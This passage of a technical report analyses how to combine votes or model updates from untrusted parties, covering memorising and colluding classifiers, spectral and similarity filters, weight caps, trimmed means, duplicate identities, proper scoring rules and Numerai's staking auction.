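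A small group of colluding parties can therefore outweigh a larger number of honest ones. An honest party with 30% error adds 0.16 to its block's eigenvalue, while a cartel member that follows its target exactly adds 1. Two memorising parties that share their coin flips have an eigenvalue of 2, against 1.12 for seven honest parties, so they take over the vote, which is then right half the time. A plain majority vote of the same nine parties would be right 80.9% of the time. Outweighing the two colluders takes 13 honest parties with 30% error, or four with 10% error (own calculations).

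The paper reports more encouraging results for larger cartels. With 20% of the classifiers in a cartel, the spectral vote was still nearly perfect, while a majority vote was not. With 33%, the spectral vote was still significantly more accurate. However, 33 members that matched their target exactly would have had an eigenvalue of 33, compared with about 6 for the 67 honest classifiers (own calculation). The simulated members must therefore have followed their target loosely, so these results are weak evidence of how the spectral vote would perform against a well-coordinated group.

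### Filters based on similarity to the group

Simpler filters compare each submission with the average of all submissions. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) presents such a filter for parties that train a joint model. Each party sends an update to the model, and the server measures the angle between that update and the average. The cosine of this angle is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The server discards every update whose cosine falls below a threshold and averages the rest. An optional version weights each remaining update by 1/(1 − cosine), so the updates closest in direction to the average count most.

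The server also publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the filter correctly, without revealing which updates it rejected or how many. This secrecy serves a similar purpose to the Ladder's limited feedback, because attackers who learn which submissions fail can adjust the next ones to land just inside the threshold.

The experiments covered six attacks, with 10% to 40% of the parties malicious. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters shared among 30 parties, the filter classified every party correctly under five of the attacks. The sixth, Min-sum, optimises malicious updates to get past such defences, and it reduced the share of correctly classified parties from about 91% to 81% as the number of attackers grew. Across three datasets, the joint model lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average compared with training without an attack.

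This is a good result, but taking the median of each model parameter, without identifying any attackers, reduced accuracy by only 2.8 points. The accuracy tests also used a fixed threshold and equal weights, so they provide no evidence about the 1/(1 − cosine) weights. None of the six attacks involved memorised labels.

A combiner could apply the same measure to the parties' votes. With seven honest parties at 30% error and one memorising party, the cosine on new cases is 0.51 for an honest party and 0.26 for the memorising one. The formula gives the memorising party two thirds of an honest party's weight, which is too little to overturn any majority of the seven honest parties. On the shared sample, it would get three times an honest party's weight, because its answers there are the true labels, which lie closer to the average vote than any honest party's answers do (own calculations).

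Collusion also defeats this filter. If two memorising parties share their coin flips, their cosine on new cases is 0.475, slightly higher than the honest parties' 0.466, so a filter that favours similarity to the average would rank the colluders higher (own calculation). Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) found more generally in *Cronus* that two colluding parties can gain control of rules that reweight submissions by their distance from the average.

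### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a screening system that has run with real money and open registration on Bittensor, the network that also hosts ORO's competition. Participants train a language model together over the internet. In each round, they propose changes to the model's parameters, and a validator decides whose changes to use and how to divide the reward.

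The validator scores a proposal by how much it reduces the model's loss on a small random batch of training data. It measures the loss on that batch before and after applying a scaled-down version of the proposed change. These scores fluctuate widely from round to round, and the validator has time to examine only a few participants each round (five in the live run). It therefore converts the scores into a rating based on how participants rank against one another over many rounds, much like ratings in competitive games.

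A second comparison checks whether participants did their own work. Each participant must train on a different assigned portion of the data. The validator measures how much the proposal lowers the loss on this portion and on random data. It records +1 if the loss fell more on the assigned portion and −1 if it fell less, and keeps a running average. A participant whose proposals do better on the assigned portion in 80% of rounds ends up with an average near 0.6, while one who copies another participant's proposal ends up near 0 (own calculation). The final score is this average multiplied by the rating, so copying earns little even when the copied proposal is excellent.

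This comparison checks whether a party did its assigned work and does not test for overfitting. A proposal that overfits its assigned data improves the model much more on that data than elsewhere, which is the result needed to pass. A memorising classifier would pass easily if the shared sample were its assigned data. The loss on random batches protects against overfitting, but only because the training data is far too large for a proposal to store. Random batches from a shared sample of 100 labels would give no protection, because a memorising party knows all 100 (own observation).

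Other rules penalise unreliable participants and discourage duplicate entries. Submitting a proposal late, in the wrong format or not at all multiplies a participant's running average by 0.75, as does working from an outdated copy of the model. Rewards grow with the square of the normalised score, so someone with ten processors earns more from one strong entry than from ten weak ones. In the live run, the 15 highest-scoring participants had equal weight in the update and everyone else had none.

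The live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a centrally trained comparison model, and the two models were within half a point of each other on two other tests. The comparison is approximate because nobody knows exactly how much data the participants processed. In a separate simulation of three participants, the ratings were correctly higher for one that trained on twice as much data and lower for one that had fallen three steps behind, but neither of those two was trying to deceive the validator.

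*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times larger, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed during the run. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, at 80.6% against 84.3%.

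On average, 24.4 participants submitted proposals in each round and the validator used 16.9 of them. The remaining 31% included poor work and suspected copies, but the system also capped the number of contributors at 20 and deliberately kept more participants active than it needed. The 31% therefore measures neither how much cheating was detected nor how often Gauntlet turned away honest work. The quality of the finished model is good evidence that open participation did not ruin the training, but weaker evidence that the screening stopped attackers, because nobody knows how many there were. The 2025 paper warns that some malicious behaviour may escape detection and that a single harmful proposal can do damage before the participant's score falls.

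### Honest parties that make the same mistakes

The spectral method assumes that honest parties err independently, but in practice they often do not. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) examined a competition in which laboratories around the world submitted more than 100 classifiers for finding mutations in DNA. Using the true labels, they found groups of classifiers whose errors were strongly related. In such data, high agreement between two classifiers does not imply that both are accurate.

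Screening can do considerable harm even when nobody cheats. In an example with seven honest parties, three rely on the same public model, have 40% error and always give the same answer. The other four have 30% error and err independently. The three identical parties dominate the leading eigenvector and decide every case, so the vote is right only 60% of the time. A plain majority would be right 69.1% of the time, and log-odds weights based on true error rates would reach 81.0% (own calculations).

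Jaffe and colleagues offer a partial remedy. In their model, each group of related classifiers follows a hidden source, and the sources err independently. To find the groups, they take four parties i, j, k and l and calculate

cov(i,j) × cov(k,l) − cov(i,l) × cov(k,j).

In a rank-one matrix this difference is always zero. For two colluders i and j with shared coin flips and two honest parties k and l with 30% error, it is 1 × 0.16 − 0 × 0, or 0.16 (own calculation). For each pair i and j, the method adds up the absolute differences over all choices of k and l, and a large total suggests that the pair belongs in the same group. Finding the grouping that best fits the matrix is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it quickly in general), so the method uses approximate clustering.

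Treating each group as a single voter would fix both examples. The three identical parties would count as one weak party, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 81.0%. The two colluders would count as one party with no relation to the others and get no weight, which would restore accuracy to 87.4% (own calculations). Errors in the clustering would reduce these gains. If nearly all parties build on the same public model, grouping may also leave fewer than the three independent sources that the method needs.

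A combiner should not treat dependence as proof of collusion, because shared software, training data and public models also produce it, as do hard problems. In the real datasets where many algorithms did little better than guessing, the matrix was far from rank one, as it is with a cartel, even though all the algorithms were ordinary.

### Honest parties that differ from the rest

Any test can reject an honest party by chance. If each of seven honest parties has a 5% risk of failing and the failures are independent, at least one fails in about 30% of screenings (own calculation). Filters with a moving threshold pose a greater risk to honest parties. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that a filter that always splits the parties into two groups could exclude up to half of the honest ones when nobody is attacking, and they describe an extra test for whether a split is necessary. If such a filter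 removed four of eight honest parties, each with a 30% error rate, the vote's accuracy would fall from 87.4% to 78.4% (own calculation).

Parties with unusual but correct data face a greater risk, because more cases will not help them. Suppose one in five patients is a child. Seven general hospitals misclassify 30% of adults and, because they apply adult rules to children, 70% of children. A children's hospital misclassifies 5% of children and guesses on adults. It is right for 59% of all patients, almost as many as the 62% for each general hospital.

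This classifier's covariance with each general hospital's classifier is negative, at −0.072, because its votes contradict theirs on children and are unrelated to theirs on adults. The spectral method would therefore estimate its accuracy at 41% and count its votes in reverse. The method would also overestimate the accuracy of the general hospitals' classifiers, at 70%, because it treats their shared mistakes about children as agreement on the truth (own calculations).

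The test singles out the party whose knowledge the group lacks. A combiner can avoid this mistake by treating a failed test as a reason to investigate. In this example, fresh labels for 12 children would be enough. The children's hospital would get at least ten right with 98% probability, and a memorising party would do so with 2% probability (own calculations). To find out that children are the cases to check, the combiner should ask any party that fails the test which cases it expects to classify well.

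### Dishonest majorities and planted faults

Votes alone can show that the parties form two camps, but not which camp predicts the truth, because the covariance matrix is the same whichever camp's labelling is correct. Every screening method therefore needs an assumption about the honest parties, such as that they outnumber the malicious ones or have the larger eigenvalue. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that at most half of the parties are malicious, and none of the aggregation rules that Chang and colleagues compare tolerates a larger share.

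Parties that memorise the shared sample do not form a camp if they act separately. If five of eight parties memorise it and guess at random and independently on new cases, each has zero covariance with every other party, and the three honest parties still determine the leading eigenvector. A memorising majority becomes dangerous when its members coordinate. A small number of fresh labels can then show which camp to trust. If one camp is right on 87.4% of new cases and the other on 50%, 20 labels identify the better camp with less than a 1% risk of error (own calculations).

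Screening also does little against errors on a few chosen cases. In the earlier example, a party with 10% error deliberately mislabels 1% of cases. This lowers its covariance with an honest party only from 0.320 to 0.313 (own calculation), and the combiner has no clean version of the classifier for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted faults are undetectable by any practical amount of testing.

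## Limiting the weight any one party can hold

A weight cap, an upper limit on any one party's share of the vote, can limit the damage from a planted fault even if the combiner cannot detect the fault. The cap applies however high a party scores, so the combiner does not have to identify which parties memorised the shared sample.

The combiner can limit weight by raising the floor on measured error. If it treats every measured error below 20% as 20%, no log-odds weight exceeds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A memorising party voting alongside seven honest parties with 30% error then has the weight of 1.64 honest votes instead of 6.25. It decides the outcome only when the honest parties split four to three, and the vote is right 80.9% of the time instead of 54.1% (own calculations).

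The limit also holds no matter how many labels the party knows. With 10,000 known labels, the memorising party's weight is still 1.39, compared with 9.90 under the earlier floor of half a mistake. Adding honest parties therefore improves the vote again. With 21 of them, the vote is right 96.2% of the time, close to the 97.4% they would reach without the attacker (own calculations).

The results are even better against parties that mix a real model with a table of known labels. If such a party has a model with 30% error and memorises the whole sample, accuracy stays at 87.4%, compared with 72.5% under the earlier floor. A cap also helps against errors on chosen cases, which fresh labels and screening barely affect. The party that targets 1% of cases and memorises the sample could make the group mislabel 92% of those cases. A 20% floor reduces this to 35%, and equal votes reduce it to 24% (own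 calculations).

A cap on vote share also limits weight gained in other ways. In federated learning, the server usually weights each party's update by the size of its dataset. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that parties declare this size themselves and the server cannot check it. If seven honest parties have 1,000 examples each and an attacker claims 10,000, the attacker gets 59% of the weight (own calculation). A 25% cap would limit the attacker to that share however many examples it claimed.

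### What a cap costs

Limits on weight also apply to honest parties that deserve a large say. Suppose one party is right 95% of the time and six others are each right 60% of the time. With log-odds weights, the strong party decides every case, so the vote is right 95% of the time, compared with only 80.7% under equal votes. The table compares six rules on this group and on the seven equal parties, with 100 shared labels and ties settled by a coin toss (own calculations).

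| Rule | Memorising party's weight, in votes of a 30%-error party | Seven equal parties, with memoriser | One strong and six weak, no attack | One strong and six weak, with memoriser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, floor 0.5% | 6.25 | 54.1% | 95.0% | 52.2% |
| Log-odds, floor 10% | 2.59 | 80.9% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Log-odds, floor 20% | 1.64 | 80.9% | 92.3% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy minus 50% | 2.50 | 80.9% | 94.8% | 75.4% |
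| Accuracy | 1.43 | 80.9% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Equal votes | 1 | 84.2% | 80.7% | 77.4% |

Four of the rules give 80.9% for the seven equal parties because an attacker whose weight is between one and three honest votes can overturn only four-to-three majorities. Every floor between 7.3% and 30% keeps the attacker's weight in that range, so a strict floor protects this group no better than a mild one.

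Weights proportional to accuracy do no better than equal votes when the strong party is present. A party with 95% accuracy gets only 1.58 times the weight of one with 60%, so the strong party can break a tie among the six weak ones but cannot overturn a four-to-two majority. A floor on log-odds weights preserves much more of the strong party's advantage. When a memorising party joins, the floor gives it the same weight as the strong party. The two cancel out whenever they disagree, which leaves the decision to the other six.

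Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. For the group with one strong party, equal votes beat the 0.5% floor only if the chance of a memorising party exceeds about 36%. For a 20% floor the threshold is 8.5%, and for a 10% floor it is about 0.5% (own calculations). If the honest parties are equally good, their weights should be equal, so a cap does no harm. A combiner who expects large differences in skill should set the floor near the lowest error they believe an honest party could achieve.

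A floor also weakens the incentive to improve a classifier. Under a 20% floor, a party that lowers its error from 20% to 5% gains no weight.

An error floor fails if honest parties are only slightly better than chance. With 45% error, an honest party's weight is 0.20, so a memorising party whose weight the floor limits to 1.39 still outvotes six of them. Seven honest parties would be right 60.8% of the time on their own and 50.6% with the memoriser. Capping each party's share of the total weight at 25% would keep accuracy at 58.2%, because the cap depends on the other parties' total weight and not on their accuracy (own calculations).

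*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) caps each party's weight during the training of a joint model. The server chooses the model and the parties' weights together to make the weighted sum of the parties' losses small. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. Without the cap, the sum for a fixed model would be smallest if the party with the lowest loss had all the weight. The cap forces the server to spread the weight over at least 1/t parties (own derivation).

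If up to b of the n parties may be malicious, the tightest version sets s to n − b and t to 1/(n − b). The server then has to exclude b parties and weight the rest equally. Parsa and colleagues argue that a looser cap is better when the parties' data differ, because the server can give more weight to parties that hold examples of rare labels. Copying the tight version in a vote on known labels would be a mistake, because a combiner that excluded the party with the highest measured error would drop an honest party and keep the memorising one (own observation).

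### Medians and trimmed means of probabilities

Some classifiers return a probability for each label instead of a single answer. Averaging these probabilities gives every party the same nominal weight, but a confident party moves the average further. Suppose five honest parties put the probability of +1 at 0.6, two put it at 0.4, and an attacker puts it at 0. The average is 0.475, so the combiner chooses −1, although five of the seven honest parties favoured +1.

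The median of the eight figures is 0.6, so the combiner would choose +1. A trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest figures and averages the rest. With f = 1 it gives 0.53, which is also above one half, so the combiner would choose the correct label, +1. When every party reports only 0 or 1, both rules reduce to a majority vote (own calculations).

Both rules also discard confident predictions from honest parties. If one party correctly puts the probability of +1 at 0.99 and six unsure parties put it at 0.45, the average is 0.53 but the median is 0.45 (own calculation), so the party that recognised the case has no effect on the median.

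*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) analyses such rules for parties that keep their models local and answer queries from a central server. On each query, up to f of the n parties may return any probabilities, where f is less than half of n. These parties are unknown to the server and can change between queries.

Their guarantee compares the trimmed mean with the plain average of the answers all n parties would have given without corruption. The two rules choose the same label, whatever the corrupted parties return, if

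margin > 2(√(κn/(n−f)) + √(f/(n−f))) σ, with κ = (6f/(n−2f))(1 + f/(n−2f)).

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most probable labels in the uncorrupted average, and σ is the standard deviation of the parties' probabilities for the label on which they differ most. The trimmed mean is therefore safe where honest parties agree closely or the average strongly favours one label. When two labels are almost tied, an average very close to the uncorrupted one can still give a different answer.

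For eight parties with one corrupted, the margin must exceed 3.07σ. This condition is stricter than necessary. If the parties report either 0 or 1, it certifies only unanimous votes, even though one party cannot overturn a majority of six to two. For 17 parties with four corrupted, the margin must exceed 5.6σ. Since no margin is larger than 1, this requires σ to be below 0.18 (own calculations).

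The experiments used 17 parties with different data, four of them malicious, and six attacks. On CIFAR-100 the results were as follows.

| Combining rule | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0% | 39.3% |
| Median | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.8% | 44.9% |
| Trained network with trimmed mean | 79.6% | 49.6% |

The median lost more than six points when nobody attacked and gained little under the worst attack. Under four of the six attacks, it did worse than the plain mean. The trimmed mean was a better trade-off, but it still lost almost 33 points.

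These figures overstate the threat from a memorising party. In the worst attack, the malicious parties knew the combining rule and the right answer and coordinated their answers to cause a mistake, whereas a memorising party only guesses on new cases. The combining rules also ignored past scores, so the experiments do not measure how much influence a party could gain by fitting known labels.

The last row of the table shows the method Dhasade and colleagues propose. They train a neural network to combine the parties' answers, using labelled data that the server has set aside and simulating attackers among the parties. Across three datasets, the network's worst result was 4.7 to 22.2 points better than the worst result of the best fixed rule. The network's output does not depend on the order of the answers, so it cannot learn to give a particular party more weight.

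That protection could fail if the parties knew the labels on which the server trained the network. A party that had memorised those labels could report a distinctive probability, such as 0.999, with every answer. The network might learn that answers with this probability are always right, and the party could then report the same probability on new cases (own observation).

### Soft labels

An equal vote can still give one party great influence when the others are split. In *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, Hamm, Cao and Belkin consider M parties whose classifiers vote on the labels of new examples, which are then used to train a single classifier. If the other M − 1 votes are tied on every example, the remaining party decides every label, and replacing its classifier with the exact opposite would reverse every label in the training set.

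Their remedy is to train on soft labels. If 60% of the parties vote +1 on an example, the training procedure counts it as 60% positive and 40% negative instead of fully positive. With M parties, one party can change this fraction by at most 1/M, or 12.5 percentage points when there are eight parties.

The change also limits how much one party can alter the trained classifier. For a linear classifier with M parties and regularisation strength λ, which sets the penalty on large parameters, replacing one party can move the parameters a distance of at most 2/λ under majority labels and 2/(λM) under soft labels. These limits hold even if the replacement is a memorising classifier. However, with 1,000 parties and the experiments' value of λ = 0.0001, the soft-label limit is 20, which is still enough to reverse a near-certain prediction (own calculation).

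Hamm and colleagues wanted this limit for privacy. They add noise to the finished classifier to hide each party's data, and they need less noise when each party has less influence on the classifier. In a test with 1,000 simulated users of wearable devices, each with six examples of physical activity, soft labels gave 76% accuracy without noise and majority labels gave 79%. Once the privacy noise was added, majority labels soon became useless, while soft labels lost much less accuracy. No party attacked the system, so the test shows how much accuracy soft labels lose without noise, but not how well they resist manipulation.

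Soft labels help only if the combiner uses the fractions, either to train a model or to report how sure the group is. If it picks the label with more than half the votes, the result is the same as a majority vote.

### A limit on groups of parties

Several parties below the cap can still be powerful together. Under a 20% floor, two memorising parties that share their guesses together have the weight of 3.27 honest votes, and the vote's accuracy with seven honest parties falls to 66.3% (own calculation). *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds a similar weakness in two common rules for combining model updates, centered clipping and the Huber aggregator. Both limit the pull of distant updates without removing it, so many outliers can still bias the result. The paper's alternative uses a loss that stops growing beyond a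 certain distance, so very distant updates have no pull. A memorising party's votes on new cases are not distant in this sense, since each is an ordinary +1 or −1.

*Fairis* proves a limit on the total weight of a colluding group. Its rule gives each party a weight proportional to c − F, where c is a constant slightly above 1 and F measures how unequally the party's model treats two groups of people, from 0 (equal treatment) to 1. If a colluding party's F rises, the colluders' combined weight and the total weight of all parties fall by the same amount, so the colluders' share falls. A colluding minority therefore has its largest share when all its members have F = 0.

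This is useful if a bad classifier must have a bad score, but a bad classifier can score perfectly by memorising. With measured error in place of F and c = 1.01, a memorising party has 1.42 times the weight of an honest party with 30% error. Three memorising parties among ten would hold 38% of the vote (own calculations). Their share stays below half because the formula allows only a narrow range of weights. The theorem adds no protection because these parties already have perfect scores.

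The proof assumes that parties report their scores honestly, and the experiments involved only one attacker at a time. On Taiwanese credit data, the rule cut an attacker's share from 33.3% to 19.8%, although the attacker's accuracy was only about half a percentage point below normal. On census data, a mild attacker got 34.3%, slightly more than an equal share, because the honest parties' models were even less fair. On a small German credit dataset, every party's model fitted its own data perfectly, so all the scores became zero and all the weights equal. The same would happen in a vote where every party memorised the shared sample.

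The rule also limits the size of each party's update, because a party with a small weight could otherwise compensate by sending a large update. Votes and probabilities are already limited in size, but the logarithms of probabilities are not, so if a combiner adds up logarithms, a single party could rule out a label by giving it a probability of zero (own observation).

### One actor under many names

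The most serious objection to caps is that one actor can enter several times. With 100 known labels and the 0.5% floor, two memorising entries that share their guesses can overrule seven honest parties that all agree. The attacker needs three entries with a 10% floor, five with a 20% floor, and eight with equal votes (own calculations). If registering another name is free, these differences hardly matter. With equal votes, the attacker doesn't even need to memorise anything, because each entry gets a full vote regardless.

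An actor that can add names at will can also undermine the assumptions of robust combining rules. *Federated Learning* (2021) notes that these rules generally require an upper limit on the fraction of unreliable participants. The actor can exceed any assumed limit by adding enough names. The median does not require this limit, but it too fails once one actor controls more than half of the entries.

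The entries do most damage when they act together. In an equal vote with seven honest parties, eight entries that guess independently lower the accuracy to 77.6%, while eight that share their guesses lower it to 50% (own calculations). Sharing guesses also exposes them to the grouping method of Jaffe and colleagues, though the method may also merge honest parties that use the same public model.

Limiting how many identities a party can use is the more direct remedy. Parsa and colleagues have in mind a moderate number of long-standing participants, such as hospitals or banks. The combiner can sign a contract with each organisation and accept one entry from each. An organisation could still get around the limit through subsidiaries or secret agreements, but these are harder to arrange than a new account.

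Open networks often cannot check who submitted an entry, so they may require a stake, a sum of money that each participant locks up. If the stake is fixed per entry, entering under five names costs five times as much as entering under one. The stake deters an attack only if the expected gain is smaller than the cost of the stakes, including any money the attacker might forfeit.

A combiner can instead make weight depend on the amount staked, but this works badly with a cap. If weight is proportional to stake, splitting money among several names doesn't change an actor's total weight. With a 25% cap per name, splitting helps, because an actor with 60% of the money can divide it among three names and keep its full share. Splitting also helps in quadratic voting, where the number of votes grows with the square root of the budget, so dividing a budget equally among four names doubles the votes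 (own derivations). Dhasade and colleagues point out that FedQV, a quadratic voting scheme for federated learning, assumes stable identities.

Unlike a cap that favours small shares, Gauntlet's squared rewards discourage duplicate entries. But applying squared rewards to votes on known labels would increase the advantage of a party with a perfect memorised score. A cap that favours small shares therefore needs a separate identity check, which stake alone cannot provide because it measures how much money an actor has and not how many names it uses.

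## Paying parties for performance on labels not yet known

The combiner can also change a strategic party's incentives. If a party gains money or weight only when it is right about cases that nobody has labelled yet, it gains nothing by submitting a table of known labels. The party usually knows more about whether its model works or merely repeats stored answers than any outside test could reveal. This reward gives it a reason to act on that knowledge by improving the model, reporting low confidence or staying out.

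### Proper scoring rules as weight updates

Suppose each party reports the probability of a long stay instead of a plain vote, and after each case the combiner multiplies that party's weight by 1 − η × loss. The loss measures how far the report was from the outcome, which is 1 if the patient stays long and 0 otherwise. One party believes the chance of a long stay is 70%. The table shows the loss it should expect from four possible reports under two common measures of loss (own calculations).

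| Report | Expected quadratic loss | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A proper scoring rule is a reward under which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting what it believes. A reward based on quadratic loss, (p − r)² for report p and outcome r, is proper. If a party believes that r = 1 with probability b, its expected loss is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest at p = b, so a party that believes 70% does best by reporting 70%. A reward based on absolute loss, |p − r|, is not proper. The expected loss is then b + p(1 − 2b), a straight line in p, so the same party does best by reporting 100%.

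Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, proved that parties who want weight report truthfully exactly when the weight update is a proper scoring rule. A party's next weight is its current weight times the update factor, and its report affects only the factor. It therefore maximises its expected weight by maximising the expected factor, and honest reporting does this exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule. If a party can only vote +1 or −1, any update that favours right votes over wrong ones is enough to make it vote for the label it thinks more likely (own observation).

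The result matters because real rankings have used improper rules. When Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote, the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error, and those ratings could affect a pollster's income.

They also calculated how much strategic reporting can increase the combiner's loss when that loss is absolute. With honest parties, the standard weighted majority algorithm has at most twice the loss of the best party in the long run. With strategic parties, who exaggerate, it can have four times the loss that the best party's true beliefs would have incurred. Updating weights by a different proper rule, the spherical rule, lowers this limit to 2 + √2, or about 3.41. No truthful algorithm of this deterministic kind can lower it to 2.

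Randomising the prediction only partly helps. A randomised algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best party when parties are honest, but when they are strategic, the best guarantee in the paper is 2.62 times the best party's loss. No truthful randomised algorithm of this type can bring that ratio down to 1, and under mild technical conditions neither can an untruthful one.

These are worst cases. In a simulation with ten parties and 200,000 forecasts, the truthful rules came within about 0.3% of the best party's loss, while the standard rule stayed 14% above it. A combiner that can choose its loss function can avoid most of the problem by using quadratic loss, for which the standard update is already proper.

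Roughgarden and Schrijvers extend the result to colluding groups, but they measure each member's gain by that member's own belief. Suppose two parties with equal weights assign a label probabilities of 60% and 80%. If both report 70% instead, their combined quadratic loss falls by 0.02 either way, from 0.20 to 0.18 if the label is correct and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is not (own calculation). A group that shares its winnings can therefore profit by averaging its reports. This does little harm to a combined average, but it makes the parties look more alike than they are.

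### Weight as a wager

A party's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so a proper scoring rule is no longer enough to make honest reporting optimal. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one party believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of the party's own weight becomes a larger share of the total. The party can therefore increase its expected share by reporting a probability above 50%. With ten parties and η = 1/3, its best report is about 57.5% (own calculation).

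Their solution treats each party's share as money that it bets against the others. In each round every party stakes a fraction η of its share, and the stakes go back to the parties according to their losses. If πᵢ is party i's share and ℓᵢ its loss, the new share is

πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − average loss)),

where the average weights every party's loss by its share. Parties that beat the average gain exactly what the others lose, so the shares still add up to 1. Party i's own loss enters this formula with the fixed coefficient −ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and nothing else in it depends on party i's report. Under a proper loss, honesty therefore maximises its expected share. Betting only a fraction matters because a party that bet everything could lose almost all its influence on one bad forecast and take a long time to recover.

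Freeman and colleagues call this the Weighted-Score Update. With K parties, T rounds and η = √(ln K / T), its total expected loss exceeds that of the best single party by at most

2√(T ln K).

For eight parties, this is at most 0.09 per case over 1,000 cases and 0.03 over 10,000 (own calculation). On forecasting data from FiveThirtyEight, the method did almost as well as the classic multiplicative update, under which parties can gain by misreporting. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) extends the method to a combiner that follows several parties at once, with a similar guarantee.

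Suppose seven honest parties are right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence, while an eighth has memorised an old sample and guesses with full confidence on new cases. With η set for 1,000 cases, the eighth party's share falls from 12.5% to about 4% after 100 cases and to almost nothing after 1,000. If it instead reports 50% confidence on every case, its share is still about 2% after 1,000 cases, but these reports hardly affect which label wins (own calculations).

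The guarantee compares the combiner with the best single party, which is a modest standard for a vote. Seven independent parties that are each right 70% of the time are right 87.4% of the time when they vote together, but an algorithm that did no better than one of them would still satisfy the bound.

Truthfulness also holds only for parties that look one round ahead. A party's expected gain in the following round is not proportional to its share, so a party that plans further ahead may care about how much its share fluctuates as well as its average share (own derivation). *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that is exactly truthful for parties that plan further ahead and still approaches the best party's accuracy. Before each new case, the method does the following:

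1. For every past case, it draws one party at random.
2. That party gets a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss on the case.
3. The combiner follows the party with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

Each past case is a separate lottery, so a party has the best chance of selection at any later date if it reports honestly on every case. The drawback is an excess loss of order √(TK), up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 parties, √K is about five times √(ln K), so the bound is much weaker than for the one-round method (own calculation). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful method can avoid this, but have not proved it. They also assume that parties regard the cases as independent, which is doubtful if, say, a hospital can learn something about next month's admissions from this month's.

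### Proper rules reward copying known labels

All these results assume that a party is uncertain about the label. If it already knows the label, its belief is 100%, and a proper rule gives it the highest reward for reporting that belief. A party that has memorised the shared sample therefore honestly reports its beliefs to the combiner on every case in that sample.

The Weighted-Score Update raises the eighth party's share from 12.5% to about 75% when it is run over 100 labels that the party has memorised. With 1,000 memorised labels and η set accordingly, the share exceeds 99.9% (own calculations). When the same formula is run on new cases, it removes a party that is only guessing.

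A proper scoring rule therefore protects only when no party could have known the labels at submission, and with such fresh labels a party already gains no weight from memorising under the ordinary log-odds rule. Payment also gives parties a reason to report honest probabilities and, if they must put up money first, provides some information about their models before any fresh label arrives.

### Numerai's staking auction

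Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on predictions from outside data scientists, has tried to obtain this information using real money. Participants train their models on the fund's data. In 2017 Numerai wrote that its payments had until then depended on performance on historical data, although it cared about performance in live trading. In *Numeraire*, Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this gave participants a reason to overfit deliberately, and proposed that participants stake a new crypto-token on their predictions.

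A bid consisted of the number of tokens staked, s, and a confidence, c, which was the number of tokens the participant would risk to win one dollar. A contract on the Ethereum blockchain locked the stake until new data showed how well the model had done. Models were scored by log loss, which penalises giving the right label a low probability. A model passed if its log loss was below −ln 0.5, about 0.693, which is the score for answering 50% every time.

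Numerai then went down the list, starting with the highest confidence. Participants whose models passed won s/c dollars and got their tokens back, and those whose models failed lost their tokens. Once the prize money ran out, everyone further down got their tokens back and won nothing. Craib and colleagues illustrate this with a prize pool of $3,000.

| Confidence | Tokens staked | Prize sought | Passed? | Result |
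|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | $2,000 | No | Loses 10,000 tokens |
| 4 | 2,000 | $500 | Yes | Wins $500 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Wins $2,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | $5,000 | No | Loses 5,000 tokens |
| 0.5 | 300 | $600 | Yes | Wins the remaining $500 |

If a model passes with probability p and a dollar buys e tokens, the expected gain in dollars is

p × s/c − (1 − p) × s/e.

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(c + e). A participant with an overfitted model knows that p is low and should not make a confident bid, which is why Craib and colleagues call overfitting economically irrational. Numerai went further in its announcement and said that staking would "completely disincentivize overfitting".

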